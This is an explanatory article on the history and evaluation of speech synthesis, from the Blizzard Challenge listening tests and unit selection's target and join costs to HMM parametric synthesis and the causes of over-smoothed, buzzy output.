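# From Unit Selection to Neural Speech Synthesis: Naturalness, Voice Cloning and Misuse

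## How is artificial speech made, and how do listeners grade it?

Speech synthesis is the artificial production of human speech. Most of it is text-to-speech (TTS), software that turns written text into spoken audio. TTS reads screens aloud to people who cannot see them, answers company telephone lines and gives digital assistants such as Siri and Alexa their voices. It can also reproduce a particular person's voice. Researchers have used this to give personal voices to people with motor neurone disease, who often lose their own, but it also lets impostors speak in someone else's voice.

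In the 2000s, two methods of making artificial speech competed. One joined short pieces of a single speaker's recordings, and the other generated speech from a trained statistical model. Neural networks displaced both from about 2017. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, the Edinburgh speech scientist Simon King (2025) treats this as one more step in decades of steady improvement, but one that made synthetic speech good enough to sometimes pass for a human recording.

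### What writing leaves out

Text does not fully determine how a sentence is spoken. A person can say "I like apples" with the stress on any of the three words. Stress on "I" suggests that someone else does not like them, while stress on "apples" suggests a contrast with another fruit.

King uses this example to explain a difficulty that has persisted throughout the field's history. A system can learn an average way of saying the sentence from its training recordings, but averaging three stress patterns puts a faint emphasis on every word, which is not how a person would say it. Recent systems instead pick one plausible version at random. The drawback is that the same text can come out differently each time.

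Written text also doesn't always show how a word is pronounced. "I read the book" may be past or present, which changes the sound of "read". "Polish" and "polish" differ in writing only by a capital letter, so they look the same at the start of a sentence. Few people could guess how to say the Scottish name Buccleuch from its spelling.

### From text to sound

Most TTS systems supply the information missing from the text in stages, usually three. A front-end analyses the text (for example, "Polish apples cost £1.99"), an acoustic model predicts what the speech should sound like, and a waveform generator produces the audio.

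The front-end first rewrites the price as "one pound ninety nine", which simple hand-written rules do well. It works out from the grammar that "Polish" describes a nationality here. It then finds each word's pronunciation, normally in a dictionary, and writes it as a string of phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. Some front-ends also mark where the voice should pause or stress a word. Mistakes at this stage tend to be local and easy to identify, such as reading "Wed 1st" as "wed first".

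The acoustic model handles the next step, and explaining it requires some acoustics. A microphone captures speech as a waveform, a long series of air pressure measurements. Many current systems produce 24,000 of these per second. In vowels and other voiced sounds, the vocal folds open and close at a regular rate, which engineers measure as the fundamental frequency (F0) and listeners hear as pitch. Much of what people hear as stress and intonation is the movement of pitch. The throat, tongue and lips then strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. The smooth outline of energy across the frequencies is called the spectral envelope. Someone who sings "ah" and then "ee" on one note keeps the pitch and changes the envelope.

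A spectrogram shows the energy in a sound, with time along one axis and frequency along the other. A mel spectrogram uses a frequency scale that follows human hearing, which separates low frequencies more finely than high ones.

For the apple sentence, the acoustic model has to predict how long each phoneme lasts, how the pitch moves and how the envelope changes over time. Older statistical systems predicted pitch and envelope as separate sets of numbers. Many neural systems predict a mel spectrogram with 80 frequency bands. If the spectrogram has 50 columns per second, a three-second sentence requires 150 columns of 80 values, or 12,000 numbers. Errors at this stage, such as a flat melody, a slurred word or a drifting accent, are subtler than front-end errors.

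The waveform generator, called a vocoder, must turn those 12,000 numbers into 72,000 pressure values. A parametric vocoder uses hand-designed signal processing, while a neural vocoder is a trained network. Both must fill in how the individual waves line up, because a spectrogram records only how strong each frequency is. A weakness in the vocoder generally affects how the whole utterance sounds.

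Systems that join recordings fit this scheme loosely, because their "acoustic description" is a list of recorded pieces that the final stage only has to join. This may be why *Measuring a decade of progress in Text-to-Speech* (King, 2014) divides the typical system into two parts, text processing and waveform generation.

### The Blizzard Challenge

Until the mid-2000s most laboratories built voices from their own recordings, so when one system sounded better than another, nobody could tell whether the method or the speaker was responsible. Alan Black of Carnegie Mellon University and Keiichi Tokuda of the Nagoya Institute of Technology set up the Blizzard Challenge to remove that uncertainty. They modelled it on speech recognition, where shared data and standard tests had let researchers compare systems and had helped the technology improve (Black and Tokuda, 2005, *The Blizzard Challenge*).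 Six teams entered the first round. According to *Large scale evaluation of corpus-based synthesizers* (Bennett, 2005), it was the first evaluation to compare voices that different systems had built from the same data. The series is still running. *Le Challenge Blizzard 2023* (Perrotin, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2023 round, which used French, as the eighteenth. The 2025 round used Bildts, a small language of the northern Netherlands.

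The organisers first give every team the same recordings and transcripts. In 2005 these were about 1,200 sentences from each of four speakers, and by 2009 the main English task offered about 15 hours of speech from one British man. Each team builds a voice, usually over a few months. The organisers then release test sentences that no team has seen, and the teams have a few days to send back synthetic versions.

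All the entries go into one listening test, typically with more than 500 listeners. For the 2009 English tests, 482 people registered and 365 finished every section (King and Karaiskos, 2009, *The Blizzard Challenge 2009*). Some were paid students in soundproof booths in Edinburgh, and others were speech experts or volunteers listening online. In most sections a listener hears one sample from each system. The organisers vary the sentences and the order in which samples play from listener to listener, so that no system benefits from an easy sentence or a favourable position.

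The organisers include, as one of the systems, recordings of the original speaker reading the test sentences, and they do not tell listeners which samples these are. The scores for these recordings set the top of the scale and show how far the synthesisers fall short of it.

Published results identify systems only by letter. In 2009, A was natural speech, B to D were older systems that the organisers had included as benchmarks, and E to W were the nineteen teams. Teams may reveal their own letters, and readers can often work out most of the rest from the teams' papers. This partial anonymity is meant to attract companies, which have more to lose from a bad result than universities do. One firm still stayed out in 2005 because it worried about publication, and King imagined in 2014 what a corporation's managers would tell their researchers: "Of course you can enter the Blizzard Challenge,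 provided that you win." The results may therefore omit a given year's strongest commercial system.

A single round also can't prove that a method is good, because listeners grade complete systems and a high grade may reflect the engineers' skill instead. In the 2014 review, King suggests looking for patterns over several years. If independent teams keep doing well with the same technique, the technique is probably the reason. King has led the Challenge since 2007, so much of the published commentary on it comes from insiders.

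### Three grades

Listeners judge naturalness by rating one sample at a time, from 1 ("Completely Unnatural") to 5 ("Completely Natural"). They usually get no further definition of naturalness, and audio quality probably influences some of their ratings. The average of the ratings is the mean opinion score (MOS).

Suppose five listeners rate system X at 4, 4, 3, 5 and 3, for a mean opinion score (MOS) of 3.8. They rate system Y at 3, 2, 3, 4 and 2, for a MOS of 2.8, and a hidden human recording at 5, 5, 5, 4 and 5, for a MOS of 4.8. On average, these listeners found X more natural than Y, and the recording more natural than both. But the ratings for X and Y overlap, and with so few ratings, chance could account for a good part of the gap between them.

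Real tests collect far more ratings and then check whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. On the main English task of 2009, system S averaged 4.2 and system K 3.8, but the difference was not statistically significant. A mistake in the test software had left S with only 163 ratings, compared with 457 for K.

An MOS also depends on the other samples in the test, because listeners grade each sample against the others they have heard. One benchmark system, built from the same recordings both times, scored 3.3 in 2008 and 2.9 in 2009. Scores from separate tests are therefore not comparable, and an MOS reported on its own means very little.

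Speaker similarity is how much a synthetic voice sounds like the person it is meant to imitate. In 2009 listeners could play four recordings of the original speaker and one synthetic sample, then rated the similarity from 1 ("Sounds like a totally different person") to 5 ("Sounds like exactly the same person"). The organisers had added this question in 2007 to guard against cheating. Black and Tokuda had already noticed that a company could ignore the shared recordings, submit its best commercial voice and probably do very well. The grade became interesting in its own right once systems could adjust a model of many voices to a new speaker. Researchers now also compute similarity with speaker recognition software. King suspects that ordinary listeners are not very good at judging unfamiliar voices.

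Intelligibility is how accurately people can write down what they heard. Ordinary sentences test it poorly because listeners can guess a missed word from the rest, so many systems would score close to perfect. Blizzard therefore uses grammatical but meaningless sentences, such as "The unsure steaks overcame the zippy rudder." Listeners type what they hear, and the organisers calculate the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the sentence. A listener who types "The unsure snakes overcame the zippy" has one word wrong and one missing out of seven, an error rate of 29%.

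Nonsense sentences are hard to transcribe even when a human reads them. Listeners got 22% of the words wrong in natural speech in 2008, and 14% in 2009, when the organisers chose simpler words. A synthesiser's error rate should therefore be compared with the rate for natural speech. King concedes in the 2014 review that the task is unrealistic. The argument for it is that a system that matches a human on nonsense should do at least as well on sentences that make sense. Many researchers have since replaced human listeners with speech recognition software, which handles poor audio so well that it probably makes synthetic speech seem clearer than it is.

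Naturalness and intelligibility need separate grades because they can come apart: listeners may find one voice more human and another easier to follow.

### The methods in order

The main methods differ most in where the final sound comes from. The dates below follow King's history and are approximate.

| Period | Method | Where the sound comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s onward | Unit selection | Short pieces of one speaker's recordings, which the software chooses from a large database and joins |
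| 2000s to mid-2010s | Statistical parametric synthesis with hidden Markov models (HMMs), which describe each speech sound as a sequence of states | A parametric vocoder, working from the model's predictions |
| Late 2000s onward | Hybrid unit selection | Recorded pieces again, with a statistical model guiding the choice |
| About 2017 onward | Neural synthesis | A trained network, working from a mel spectrogram or, more recently, from a sequence of discrete audio codes |

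Unit selection was the first of these methods to sound good enough for mass commercial use, starting with automated telephone lines. Hybrid systems supplied early voices for Siri and Alexa, and some still run on devices because they need little computing power.

Neural networks were used in speech synthesis earlier than the last row suggests. In 2013, researchers at Google replaced the simpler statistics inside parametric systems with neural networks but kept the hand-designed vocoder. Those systems still count as statistical parametric synthesis. Neural networks began generating the waveform as well only after 2016, when Google DeepMind published WaveNet, which generates audio one sample at a time.

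## How does unit selection build sentences from recordings?

Unit selection grew out of diphone synthesis, an older method that also joined recordings but kept only one recording of each pair of neighbouring sounds. A diphone runs from the middle of one sound to the middle of the next, so "cat" needs a piece from the middle of the "k" to the middle of the vowel and another from there to the middle of the "t". Engineers cut in the middle because a sound is steadier there than at its edges, which makes the joins less noticeable. The stock of recordings was small because English has about 40 phonemes and so at most about 1,600 pairs. *Development of a female voice for a concatenative synthesis text-to-speech system* (Syrdal, 1992) describes a Bell Labs voice that started with 1,000 pieces and later grew to 2,500.

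A single recording of a pair of sounds has one pitch, length and loudness, but sentences need the pair in many versions. Diphone systems therefore used signal processing to change the pitch and length of the recorded pieces. Hunt and Black (1996) noted in *Unit Selection in a Concatenative Speech Synthesis System Using a Large Speech Database* that speech tends to sound worse the more a system alters its pitch and timing. They instead kept many recordings of each sound and looked for one that already had roughly the right pitch, length and loudness.

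Unit selection was the first method to work from complete, naturally spoken sentences, according to King. Such sentences capture how neighbouring sounds blend and how the voice rises and falls. *Making Computers Talk*, a Scientific American article by three IBM researchers, gives the example of the vowel "oo", which sounds different before the "l" of "pool" than at the end of "shampoo". The researchers' database held an average of 10,000 samples of each English phoneme. An infinite database would give perfect speech for any text, but a finite one can work because pieces from one context are often good enough in another.

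### Target cost and join cost

The standard way of choosing among the samples comes from Hunt and Black, who worked on the CHATR system at the ATR laboratory in Kyoto. According to *Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis*, by Zen, Tokuda and Black, an earlier ATR system, ν-Talk, already selected units automatically in 1992.

In CHATR, a unit is a single occurrence of a phoneme in the recordings. The front-end turns the text into a target, which lists the phonemes to speak and gives each a desired pitch, duration and loudness. The software then scores the candidate units with two costs.

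The target cost estimates how much a recorded unit differs from the one the sentence needs. It is a weighted sum of 20 to 30 differences. Some are numerical, such as the difference in pitch. Others are yes-or-no checks. For example, a unit scores 0 if its neighbour in the original recording was the right kind of sound, such as a vowel, and 1 if it was not.

The join cost, which Hunt and Black call the concatenation cost, estimates how badly two units fit together. It combines their differences in spectral shape, loudness and pitch at the point where they meet. Two units that were adjacent in the original recording have a join cost of zero, since that join is already natural. This makes the software more likely to use runs of consecutive sounds from a single recorded sentence.

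For a sequence of n units, the total cost is:

C = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ T(tᵢ, uᵢ) + Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ J(uᵢ₋₁, uᵢ) + J(S, u₁) + J(uₙ, S)

Here tᵢ is the i-th sound in the target, uᵢ is the recorded unit that fills its place, T is the target cost, J is the join cost and S is silence. The first sum adds up the target costs and the second adds up the join costs between units. The last two terms are the costs of joining the first and last units to silence. The software looks for the sequence of units with the lowest C.

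### A small example

Suppose the database has two candidate units for each of the three sounds in "cat". The costs below are invented, and the example ignores silence. Units k2 and a2 come from the same recorded word, perhaps "cap", so their join cost is zero.

| Candidate | Target cost | Cost of joining it to the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 2 | 5 to a1, 4 to a2 |
| k2 | 3 | 6 to a1, 0 to a2 |
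| a1 | 1 | 4 to t1, 5 to t2 |
| a2 | 3 | 1 to t1, 3 to t2 |
| t1 | 2 | none |
| t2 | 1 | none |

Taking the best match for each sound gives k1, a1 and t2. Their target costs add up to only 4, but the two join costs are 5 each, for a total of 14.

The search works from left to right and keeps only the lowest-cost path to each candidate. The best path to a1 goes through k1, with a total cost of 2 + 5 + 1 = 8. The best path to a2 goes through k2, with a total of 3 + 0 + 3 = 6. Reaching t1 through a2 brings the total to 6 + 1 + 2 = 9, compared with 14 through a1. For t2, the totals are 10 through a2 and 14 through a1. The lowest-cost sequence is therefore k2, a2, t1, with a total of 9. It uses the worse match for every sound, including the vowel, where a1 was much closer to the target, because its smooth joins reduce the total by more than better matches would.

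The algorithm can safely discard the higher-cost routes to a2 because whatever follows a2 adds the same cost whichever route led there. It is called the Viterbi search, a form of dynamic programming.

"Can we have lunch today?" has 16 phonemes, so with 10,000 samples of each there are 10⁶⁴ possible sequences. The left-to-right search would need only about 1.5 billion join costs (15 joins, each with 10,000 × 10,000 pairings). That is still slow, so systems discard unpromising candidates first. By keeping 10 to 20 per sound, Hunt and Black could search about 100,000 units in nearly real time on a 1990s workstation, apparently with little loss of quality.

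### Real speech, with gaps

The output sounds natural because nearly all of it is a recording of a person. In a good stretch, several sounds in a row come from one original sentence, almost unaltered. AT&T Labs began selling such a system, Natural Voices, in 2001. James Fruchterman, who ran a non-profit technology organisation, tested it with a dozen people who evaluated technology for blind users. He placed it in a gray area "where there is plausible deniability that it is a machine", according to The New York Times' *Software Is Called Capable of Copying Any Human Voice* (2001). Burdick, in *The Mathematics of ... Artificial Speech*, writes that the voices could pass for human in short phrases, but that anything long, poetic or emotional brought out odd, warbling pronunciations.

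Unit selection can sound bad when the database lacks a suitable unit, because the search always returns the best-scoring sequence available, even if it is a poor match. Zen and colleagues warn that a single bad join can ruin an utterance for the listener, and that engineers cannot rule out such joins because there are so many possible combinations. Tokuda (2019), in *Statistical approach to speech synthesis*, describes the method's quality as "hit or miss".

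*Multisyn* (Clark, Richmond and King, 2007) describes the unit selection engine of Festival, a free synthesis toolkit from Edinburgh. The engine uses diphones and checks whether each candidate comes from the right position in the phrase (three options), word (four) and syllable (four), from the right part of speech (five), and from a syllable with the right stress. If stress is simply present or absent, that makes 480 contexts. With 1,600 sound pairs, a rough count gives 768,000 different pieces, even before considering the neighbouring sounds. Many of these combinations never occur in English, but the largest voice in the paper held only about 175,000 phonemes. Most combinations are rare, yet any given sentence is fairly likely to contain at least one rare one.

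The script for that largest voice, "nina", came entirely from newspapers, and the voice read similar text well. It often did badly on lists, times and dates, and it was very poor at questions because the speaker had recorded so few of them.

Sounds at the end of a phrase caused particular trouble. If the last diphone comes from the middle of some other phrase, the result usually sounds very unnatural, and adding a heavy penalty for such units did not solve the problem. Such a unit may end a long run from one recorded sentence, and the run's free joins can outweigh the penalty, much as the free join led to the choice of a2 in the example.

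If Multisyn has no recording of a sound pair it needs, such as the vowel and the "t" in "cats", it has two fallbacks. It can extend the pieces on either side until they meet at the boundary between the two sounds, or it can substitute a similar sound, such as a weakened vowel for a full one.

Developers can avoid much of this if they know what a system will have to say. The Edinburgh team built a voice called "jon" for a computer that discussed bathroom design, using recordings of about 650 general sentences and 300 about bathrooms. The voice was generally excellent when talking about bathrooms but much worse on everything else.

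### Recording and tuning a voice

Recording more speech is the obvious way to fill gaps in the database. The databases that Hunt and Black used ranged from 10 to 150 minutes. Clark and colleagues found that half an hour was too little, because so many sound pairs were missing that the voice became hard to understand. They considered 1.4 hours, about 36,000 phonemes, the minimum for reasonable results, and the voice they built from that much was still uneven. The "Nina" voice used about five times as much speech and was noticeably better. King says commercial voices require a few tens of hours of recordings from one speaker.

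More data also creates problems. Searching "nina" took nine times as long as searching the half-hour voice. A speaker's voice also drifts over many recording sessions. Zen and colleagues report that this had become a serious issue for databases of tens of hours, since a single sentence may combine pieces recorded on different days.

Companies therefore took care over whom they recorded and where. The IBM team typically auditioned dozens of people for a pleasant voice, clear pronunciation and no strong regional accent. The successful candidate then spent more than a week in a sound booth reading several thousand sentences, which the researchers had chosen to cover English sounds in many contexts. At AT&T, Syrdal, Conkie and colleagues built small trial voices from six professional speakers who had already passed an audition (*Voice selection for speech synthesis*).

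Software then marked where each sound began and ended, using methods from speech recognition. It made mistakes, partly because speakers misread the script or left out sounds listed in the dictionary. In the Edinburgh team's experience, the difference between a good voice and an excellent one was usually the number of hours someone had spent correcting the data by hand. Kominek, Bennett and colleagues (2005), in *The Blizzard Challenge 2005 CMU Entry*, call such correction mandatory in commercial-grade work.

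Engineers also had to decide how much each part of the cost should count. Multisyn's engineers set the weights by intuition, giving 15 to the position in the phrase, 10 to stress, and so on down to 3 for the following sound. Hunt and Black had trained their weights automatically, by holding back some natural sentences and choosing the weights that made the synthetic versions most like the originals. They judged the results consistently better than those from hand-set weights. Clark and colleagues thought the gain was slight, and that minimizing audible joins mattered far more than finely balancing the weights.

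Even experienced developers struggled to tell whether a change had helped. Kominek and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried four new rules about where joins could fall, such as only at silences or at consonants like "s" and "f". Listeners preferred the best of the four to the old voice only 37.5% of the time. A new weight for pitch differences was preferred 60% of the time in the developer's own test, but only 47.5% of the time with a larger group. Every idea that survived a developer's own test scored lower when others listened, a pattern the team named "Developer's Delusion". After months of work, listeners preferred the final voice to the starting one in 60% of comparisons.

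### On the telephone

Banks and airlines were already answering calls with software that strung together recorded phrases. This worked as long as the caller wanted something the company had foreseen. Unit selection could produce any sentence, so it suited constantly changing information. IBM released its version commercially in late 2002 and had built systems that read breaking news and e-mail over the phone. AT&T priced Natural Voices in the thousands of dollars and saw call centres as likely customers. Callers to AOL and Yahoo! could soon hear their e-mail read by "Mike", one of AT&T's stock voices. Other early commercial systems included British Telecom's Laureate and Rhetorical Systems' rVoice.

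A telephone service can work with one pleasant, neutral voice. In 2014, King advised anyone with the time, the money and the right engineers to choose unit selection "every time" if they did not care about expressiveness, control or a large library of voices. Later hybrid systems kept the method in commercial use for years.

### One database, one voice

Because unit selection software hardly alters its recordings, it keeps their style. Black concluded in *Unit Selection and Emotional Speech* that anyone who wanted another style had to record more speech in it. Mark Beutnagel of AT&T said of a neutral recording that "you can't expect it to sound angry". A cheerful voice and an apologetic one could require two large databases from the same actor.

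Each new voice required a new set of recordings. AT&T offered companies a "custom voice", for which the speaker had to read in a studio for 10 to 40 hours. This made secret copying difficult, and in 2001 scientists told The New York Times that the technology was not yet good enough for fraud. The newspaper still raised the possibility that the technology might one day trick people into thinking they were hearing someone they knew. In an early prank, a boy typed "Please excuse Johnny from school" into AT&T's demonstration website, chose a stock voice called Crystal, and played the result to his principal's office over the phone.

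Building a voice without the speaker's cooperation was difficult but not impossible. Lawrence Rabiner, a vice president at AT&T Labs, hoped to revive the voice of the late baseball announcer Harry Caray from archive recordings. The Edinburgh company CereProc later used existing recordings to build a voice for the film critic Roger Ebert, who had lost his own to cancer. These were many hours of old television recordings, according to Inside Science's *Speech Synthesizer Helps Movie Critic* (2010), or mainly his DVD commentaries, according to CBS News. Although Ebert had spent decades on air, much of the material was hard to use because of background music, other speakers and changes of studio.

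Ebert wanted the voice. CereProc had also put a George W. Bush voice online that spoke whatever visitors typed, and Ebert linked to it on his blog. Presidents and broadcasters leave many hours of recorded speech, but in the 2000s few private people had left enough for a stranger to build a voice this way.

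## How does a statistical model generate speech, and why did it sound buzzy or muffled?

A statistical parametric voice needs recordings only for training, whereas a unit selection voice has to keep them because it plays them back. Software calculates the average and the usual spread of each kind of sound, and the system then generates speech from those figures alone. Tokuda, whose colleagues released the widely used free toolkit HTS, dates the approach based on hidden Markov models (HMMs) to 1995.

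The output had no bad joins, but it sounded artificial throughout. Researchers usually called it "buzzy" or "muffled". The buzz came mostly from the vocoder and the muffling mostly from averaging.

### Recordings become numbers

A parametric vocoder treats speech as a sound source passing through a filter. The source is the vibration of the vocal folds, or a hiss of air in sounds like "s". The filter is the effect of the throat, tongue and lips on that sound, and the spectral envelope describes it.

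STRAIGHT, a vocoder that Hideki Kawahara developed and many research systems adopted, measures the envelope, pitch and aperiodicity of speech every few milliseconds. Aperiodicity is the amount of noise mixed into the voice in each frequency band. Engineers then compress the envelope into a few dozen values called mel-cepstral coefficients. The first gives the overall energy, the second the balance between low and high frequencies, and later ones add finer detail.

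A typical set-up has 40 of these coefficients, one pitch value and five aperiodicity values. With a new set, called a frame, every 5 milliseconds, a second of speech becomes 9,200 numbers. The software also calculates how fast each number is rising or falling, and whether that change is speeding up. The system later uses these extra values, called dynamic features, to produce a smooth curve.

### States, contexts and decision trees

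An HMM divides each phoneme into a fixed sequence of states, usually five, from the start of the sound to its end. For each state, the model stores a mean and a variance for every number in the frame. Training alternates between estimating which frames belong to which state and recalculating the means and variances from those estimates.

A single set of five states for each phoneme would be too crude, so the models also account for context. Tokuda's list includes the neighbouring phonemes, the syllable's stress, and the word's part of speech and position in the phrase. With 40 phonemes, considering just two neighbours on each side gives about 100 million combinations, while an hour of speech holds only some tens of thousands of phonemes. Almost every sound in the recordings is therefore the only example of its exact context, and most sounds in a new sentence have no exact match.

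Decision trees solve this by grouping similar contexts. The software starts with all the frames for one state of a phoneme and tries many yes-or-no questions, such as whether the next sound is silence or whether the previous one is voiced. It keeps the question that splits the frames into the two most internally consistent groups, then repeats the process on each group until further splits add too little consistency. All the frames in a final group, or leaf, contribute to one shared mean and variance. The vowels of "cat" and "cap" might end up in the same leaf.

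At synthesis time the system answers the same questions about the new sentence and follows the tree to a leaf. Every path ends at a leaf, so the system never lacks a unit the way Multisyn did. Pitch, envelope and duration have separate trees because different questions matter for each.

The size of the trees affects the sound. In *Autoregressive clustering for HMM speech synthesis*, Shannon and Byrne trained a variant of the HMM on about an hour of one speaker and varied the number of leaves for the envelope. Between 1,000 and 3,000 leaves worked best, which gave each leaf an average of 650 to 220 frames, or roughly three seconds to one second of speech. Their 34 listeners gave the best versions an MOS of 2.7, compared with 4.8 for real recordings. With progressively fewer leaves, the score fell to 2.3, 1.9 and finally 1.2.

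### How long each sound lasts

The model also needs a length for each state. In an ordinary HMM, the chance of moving to the next state is the same in every frame. If that chance is one in five, a state lasts five frames on average, but its most likely length is one frame. The lengths of real speech sounds are not distributed this way. Systems still worked adequately because they used the average length.

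Later versions, called hidden semi-Markov models, store a mean and variance for each state's duration. A small listening test found an improvement, and HTS adopted the change as standard. Henter, King and colleagues suspect in *Analysing Shortcomings of Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis* (2018) that the benefit came mainly from better sorting of frames into states during training, because the system still gives each state its average length when generating speech.

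### Generating the curve

Once the system knows which states a sentence passes through and for how long, it could simply output each state's mean. The result would be a staircase, flat within each state and jumping at every boundary. The dynamic features prevent this. For each parameter, the system calculates:

c = (WᵀΣ⁻¹W)⁻¹ WᵀΣ⁻¹μ

Here c is the curve to be generated, with one value per frame. μ lists the stored means for the value, its rate of change and its acceleration in every frame, and Σ contains the corresponding variances. W is a fixed matrix that calculates the rates of change and accelerations from c.

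The formula finds the curve that departs least from all the stored means taken together. It squares each departure and divides it by the corresponding variance, so the curve stays closest to the means around which the recordings varied least.

Suppose a pitch curve passes through two states, each lasting two frames, with means of 100 and 120 Hz. Assume that the mean change between frames is zero and all variances are equal, and ignore acceleration. The staircase is 100, 100, 120, 120. It matches the state means, but its 20 Hz jump departs from the expected change of zero, giving a squared departure of 400. The formula instead gives about 103, 106, 114, 117. Every frame is 3 to 6 Hz from its state mean, but the largest jump is under 9 Hz, and the squared departures from the state means and from zero change total only 171.

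The vocoder then turns the curves into sound. It produces pulses at the generated pitch for voiced sounds and noise for unvoiced ones, mixes the two according to the aperiodicity, and filters the result through the generated envelope.

The same text always gives the same output, because the formula returns the model's average curve. Researchers tried drawing a random curve from the model instead, but the result sounded "warbly" and "bubbly". The models described real variation so poorly that their average was the better choice.

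### Why averages sound muffled

Averaging removes detail. Suppose a speaker says the same vowel three times, and a resonance of the throat falls at a slightly different frequency each time. The table gives invented energy levels in decibels for five neighbouring frequency bands.

| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 50 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Second reading | 40 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
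| Third reading | 40 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Average | 43 | 53 | 57 | 53 | 43 |

Each reading has a sharp peak of 70, which stands 30 above its lowest band. The average has a low, broad hump only 13 above its lowest bands. Listeners rely on these peaks to recognise vowels, and speech with flattened peaks sounds muffled. Averaging mel-cepstral coefficients has the same effect, because they are another way of representing the envelope.

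Averaging also narrows the range of values that a curve covers over time. In the pitch example, the staircase runs from 100 to 120 Hz, but the smooth curve runs only from 103 to 117 Hz. Researchers call both effects over-smoothing.

The standard remedy uses global variance, a measure of how much a parameter varies around its average over a whole utterance. In the pitch example, the generated curve has a standard deviation of about 6 Hz. If the standard deviation in the speaker's real utterances is about 10 Hz, the simplest correction multiplies every distance from the average by 1.7, and the curve becomes 98, 103, 117, 122. The best-known version, by Tomoki Toda and Keiichi Tokuda, builds the correction into the generation step, where the software searches for a curve that is close to the stored means and has a typical overall variance.

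This greatly improved the sound, and researchers repeated the finding with many systems and voices. It also makes the curve less probable under the model. The most probable curve is untypical of real speech, because no real utterance is average in every frame.

The correction cannot restore lost detail. Stretching the averaged envelope in the table until it varies as much as a single reading gives 37, 57, 63, 57, 37. The hump is taller but still much broader than the peak in any of the three readings.

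### Why the vocoder buzzes

A vocoder degrades speech even without a statistical model. Researchers can test this by re-encoding a recording, which means converting it into vocoder parameters and straight back into sound. The result shows the best quality that any system using that vocoder could achieve.

The simplest source for voiced sounds is a train of identical pulses at exactly the right pitch. *A comparison between STRAIGHT, glottal, and sinusoidal vocoding* (Airaksinen, Juvela and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting voice as "robotic" and "buzzy". STRAIGHT reduces the buzz by adding noise in the bands where the original voice was noisy, but it still simplifies the source considerably.

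STRAIGHT treats the source as equally strong at every frequency, so the filter does all the shaping. In real speech, the balance of frequencies that the vocal folds produce changes with pitch and speaking style. STRAIGHT also discards the phase of the source, which is how its component waves line up, so the rebuilt pulses have the wrong shape.

Other losses affect particular kinds of speech. Many vocoders treat each frame as either voiced or unvoiced, although the voice often fades in or out between a vowel and a consonant. In creaky voice, which many people use at the end of a sentence, the vocal folds open and close irregularly. Vocoders tend to model this irregularity as noise, which makes creaky speech sound hoarse.

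Airaksinen and colleagues measured the loss with two male and two female English voices. Sixteen listeners in soundproof booths compared re-encoded sentences with the original recordings and rated their quality from 0 to 100. STRAIGHT averaged 49.7, while the best of the four vocoders, a newer design called PML, averaged 60.5.

The loss also depended heavily on the speaker. STRAIGHT scored 57.9 with "Nick", a calm voice in a clean recording, and 40.1 with "Roger", an expressive voice recorded in a room with an audible echo. Henter, King and colleagues use "vocodability" to mean how well a voice suits a vocoder, and note that it may influence which speakers developers choose.

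When a trained model supplied the parameters instead of a real recording, STRAIGHT averaged 36.5 and PML 47.1. Those scores come from a separate test, so the drop is only a rough guide to how much the model degraded the speech. Another vocoder scored higher with the model than without it, probably because ratings depend on the other samples in a test.

### Separating the causes

In their 2009 review, Zen, Tokuda and Black blamed the lost quality on the vocoder, the accuracy of the acoustic model and over-smoothing. For years researchers proposed remedies for each problem without measuring how much it affected quality. In *Investigating the shortcomings of HMM synthesis*, Merritt and King (2013) wrote that they knew of no formal published study supporting the common claim about over-smoothing.

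They tested it by damaging real speech in controlled ways. They converted recordings into STRAIGHT parameters, smoothed the envelope over time or changed its variance by set amounts, and turned the result back into sound. Combining three levels of smoothing with five levels of variance gave 15 versions of each sentence. Thirty listeners heard 4,200 pairs and said whether the two samples had the same quality. The researchers used these answers to draw a map that places versions that sounded alike close together.

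Listeners clearly noticed when the variance was too high or too low. Smoothing over time made very little difference, even with windows about half a second wide.

In *Attributing modelling errors in HMM synthesis*, Merritt, Latorre and King extended the method to 22 versions, including a complete HMM system and an idealised "pseudo-HMM". The pseudo-HMM divided a real recording of the test sentence into states and replaced the frames in each state with their median. It lost detail within each state, as an HMM does, but it never mixed sounds from different sentences. The complete system was trained on 1,456 sentences and averaged frames from many contexts, such as the vowels of "cat" and "cap" in the earlier example.

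Forty-five listeners judged 6,930 pairs, and the researchers ran the test twice, once with each of two ways of encoding the envelope. Both times, the pseudo-HMM sounded much closer to re-encoded natural speech than the complete HMM system did. The researchers concluded that, once the variance is about right, averaging across contexts is the largest single cause of lost naturalness. The complete system already used the global variance correction, so the correction did not prevent this loss.

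Light smoothing over time again did no harm, but heavy smoothing did, even with windows much narrower than those Merritt and King had found almost harmless. The two studies used different speakers and speech analysis, which may explain the disagreement.

These results suggested that more detailed contexts would make a model sound better, and several studies confirmed this. Henter, Merritt and colleagues, in *Measuring the perceptual effects of modelling assumptions in speech synthesis*, asked how far that improvement could go. They recorded one British woman reading each of 30 sentences 40 times in a neutral style. All 40 readings of a sentence share the same context, so they show what a nearly perfect model would have learned about it.

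The researchers converted the readings into STRAIGHT parameters and stretched or squeezed them to match their timings. They could then take the pitch from one reading and the envelope from another, or average the envelopes of all 40. Thirty listeners rated the results from 0 to 100 beside the untouched recording, which they had to rate at 100. The researchers discarded 46 of the 595 sets of ratings because the listener had rated the untouched recording below 100.

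| Change to the speech | Average loss | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encode one reading with STRAIGHT | More than 30 points | The real recording |
| Average the envelopes of all 40 readings | 11 points | One re-encoded reading with altered timing |
| Take pitch and noise from one reading and the envelope from another | 7.6 points | One re-encoded reading with altered timing |
| Take each of the 40 envelope coefficients from a different reading | A further 22 points | The version that mixes two readings |

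The 11-point loss means that averaging degrades speech even when every example is the same sentence read by the same speaker, so better context information alone could not make averaged speech sound natural. The loss in a working system is probably larger, because an HMM also averages pitch, while this experiment kept the pitch of a single real reading.

The two mixing experiments help explain why random curves sounded so bad. Standard models treat the pitch, the noise and each envelope coefficient as unrelated once the state is known, so a random draw can combine values that never occur together in one real utterance. The average curve is the same whether or not the model makes this assumption, so it doesn't have this problem. With the most accurate model, however, a single reading sounded better than the average.

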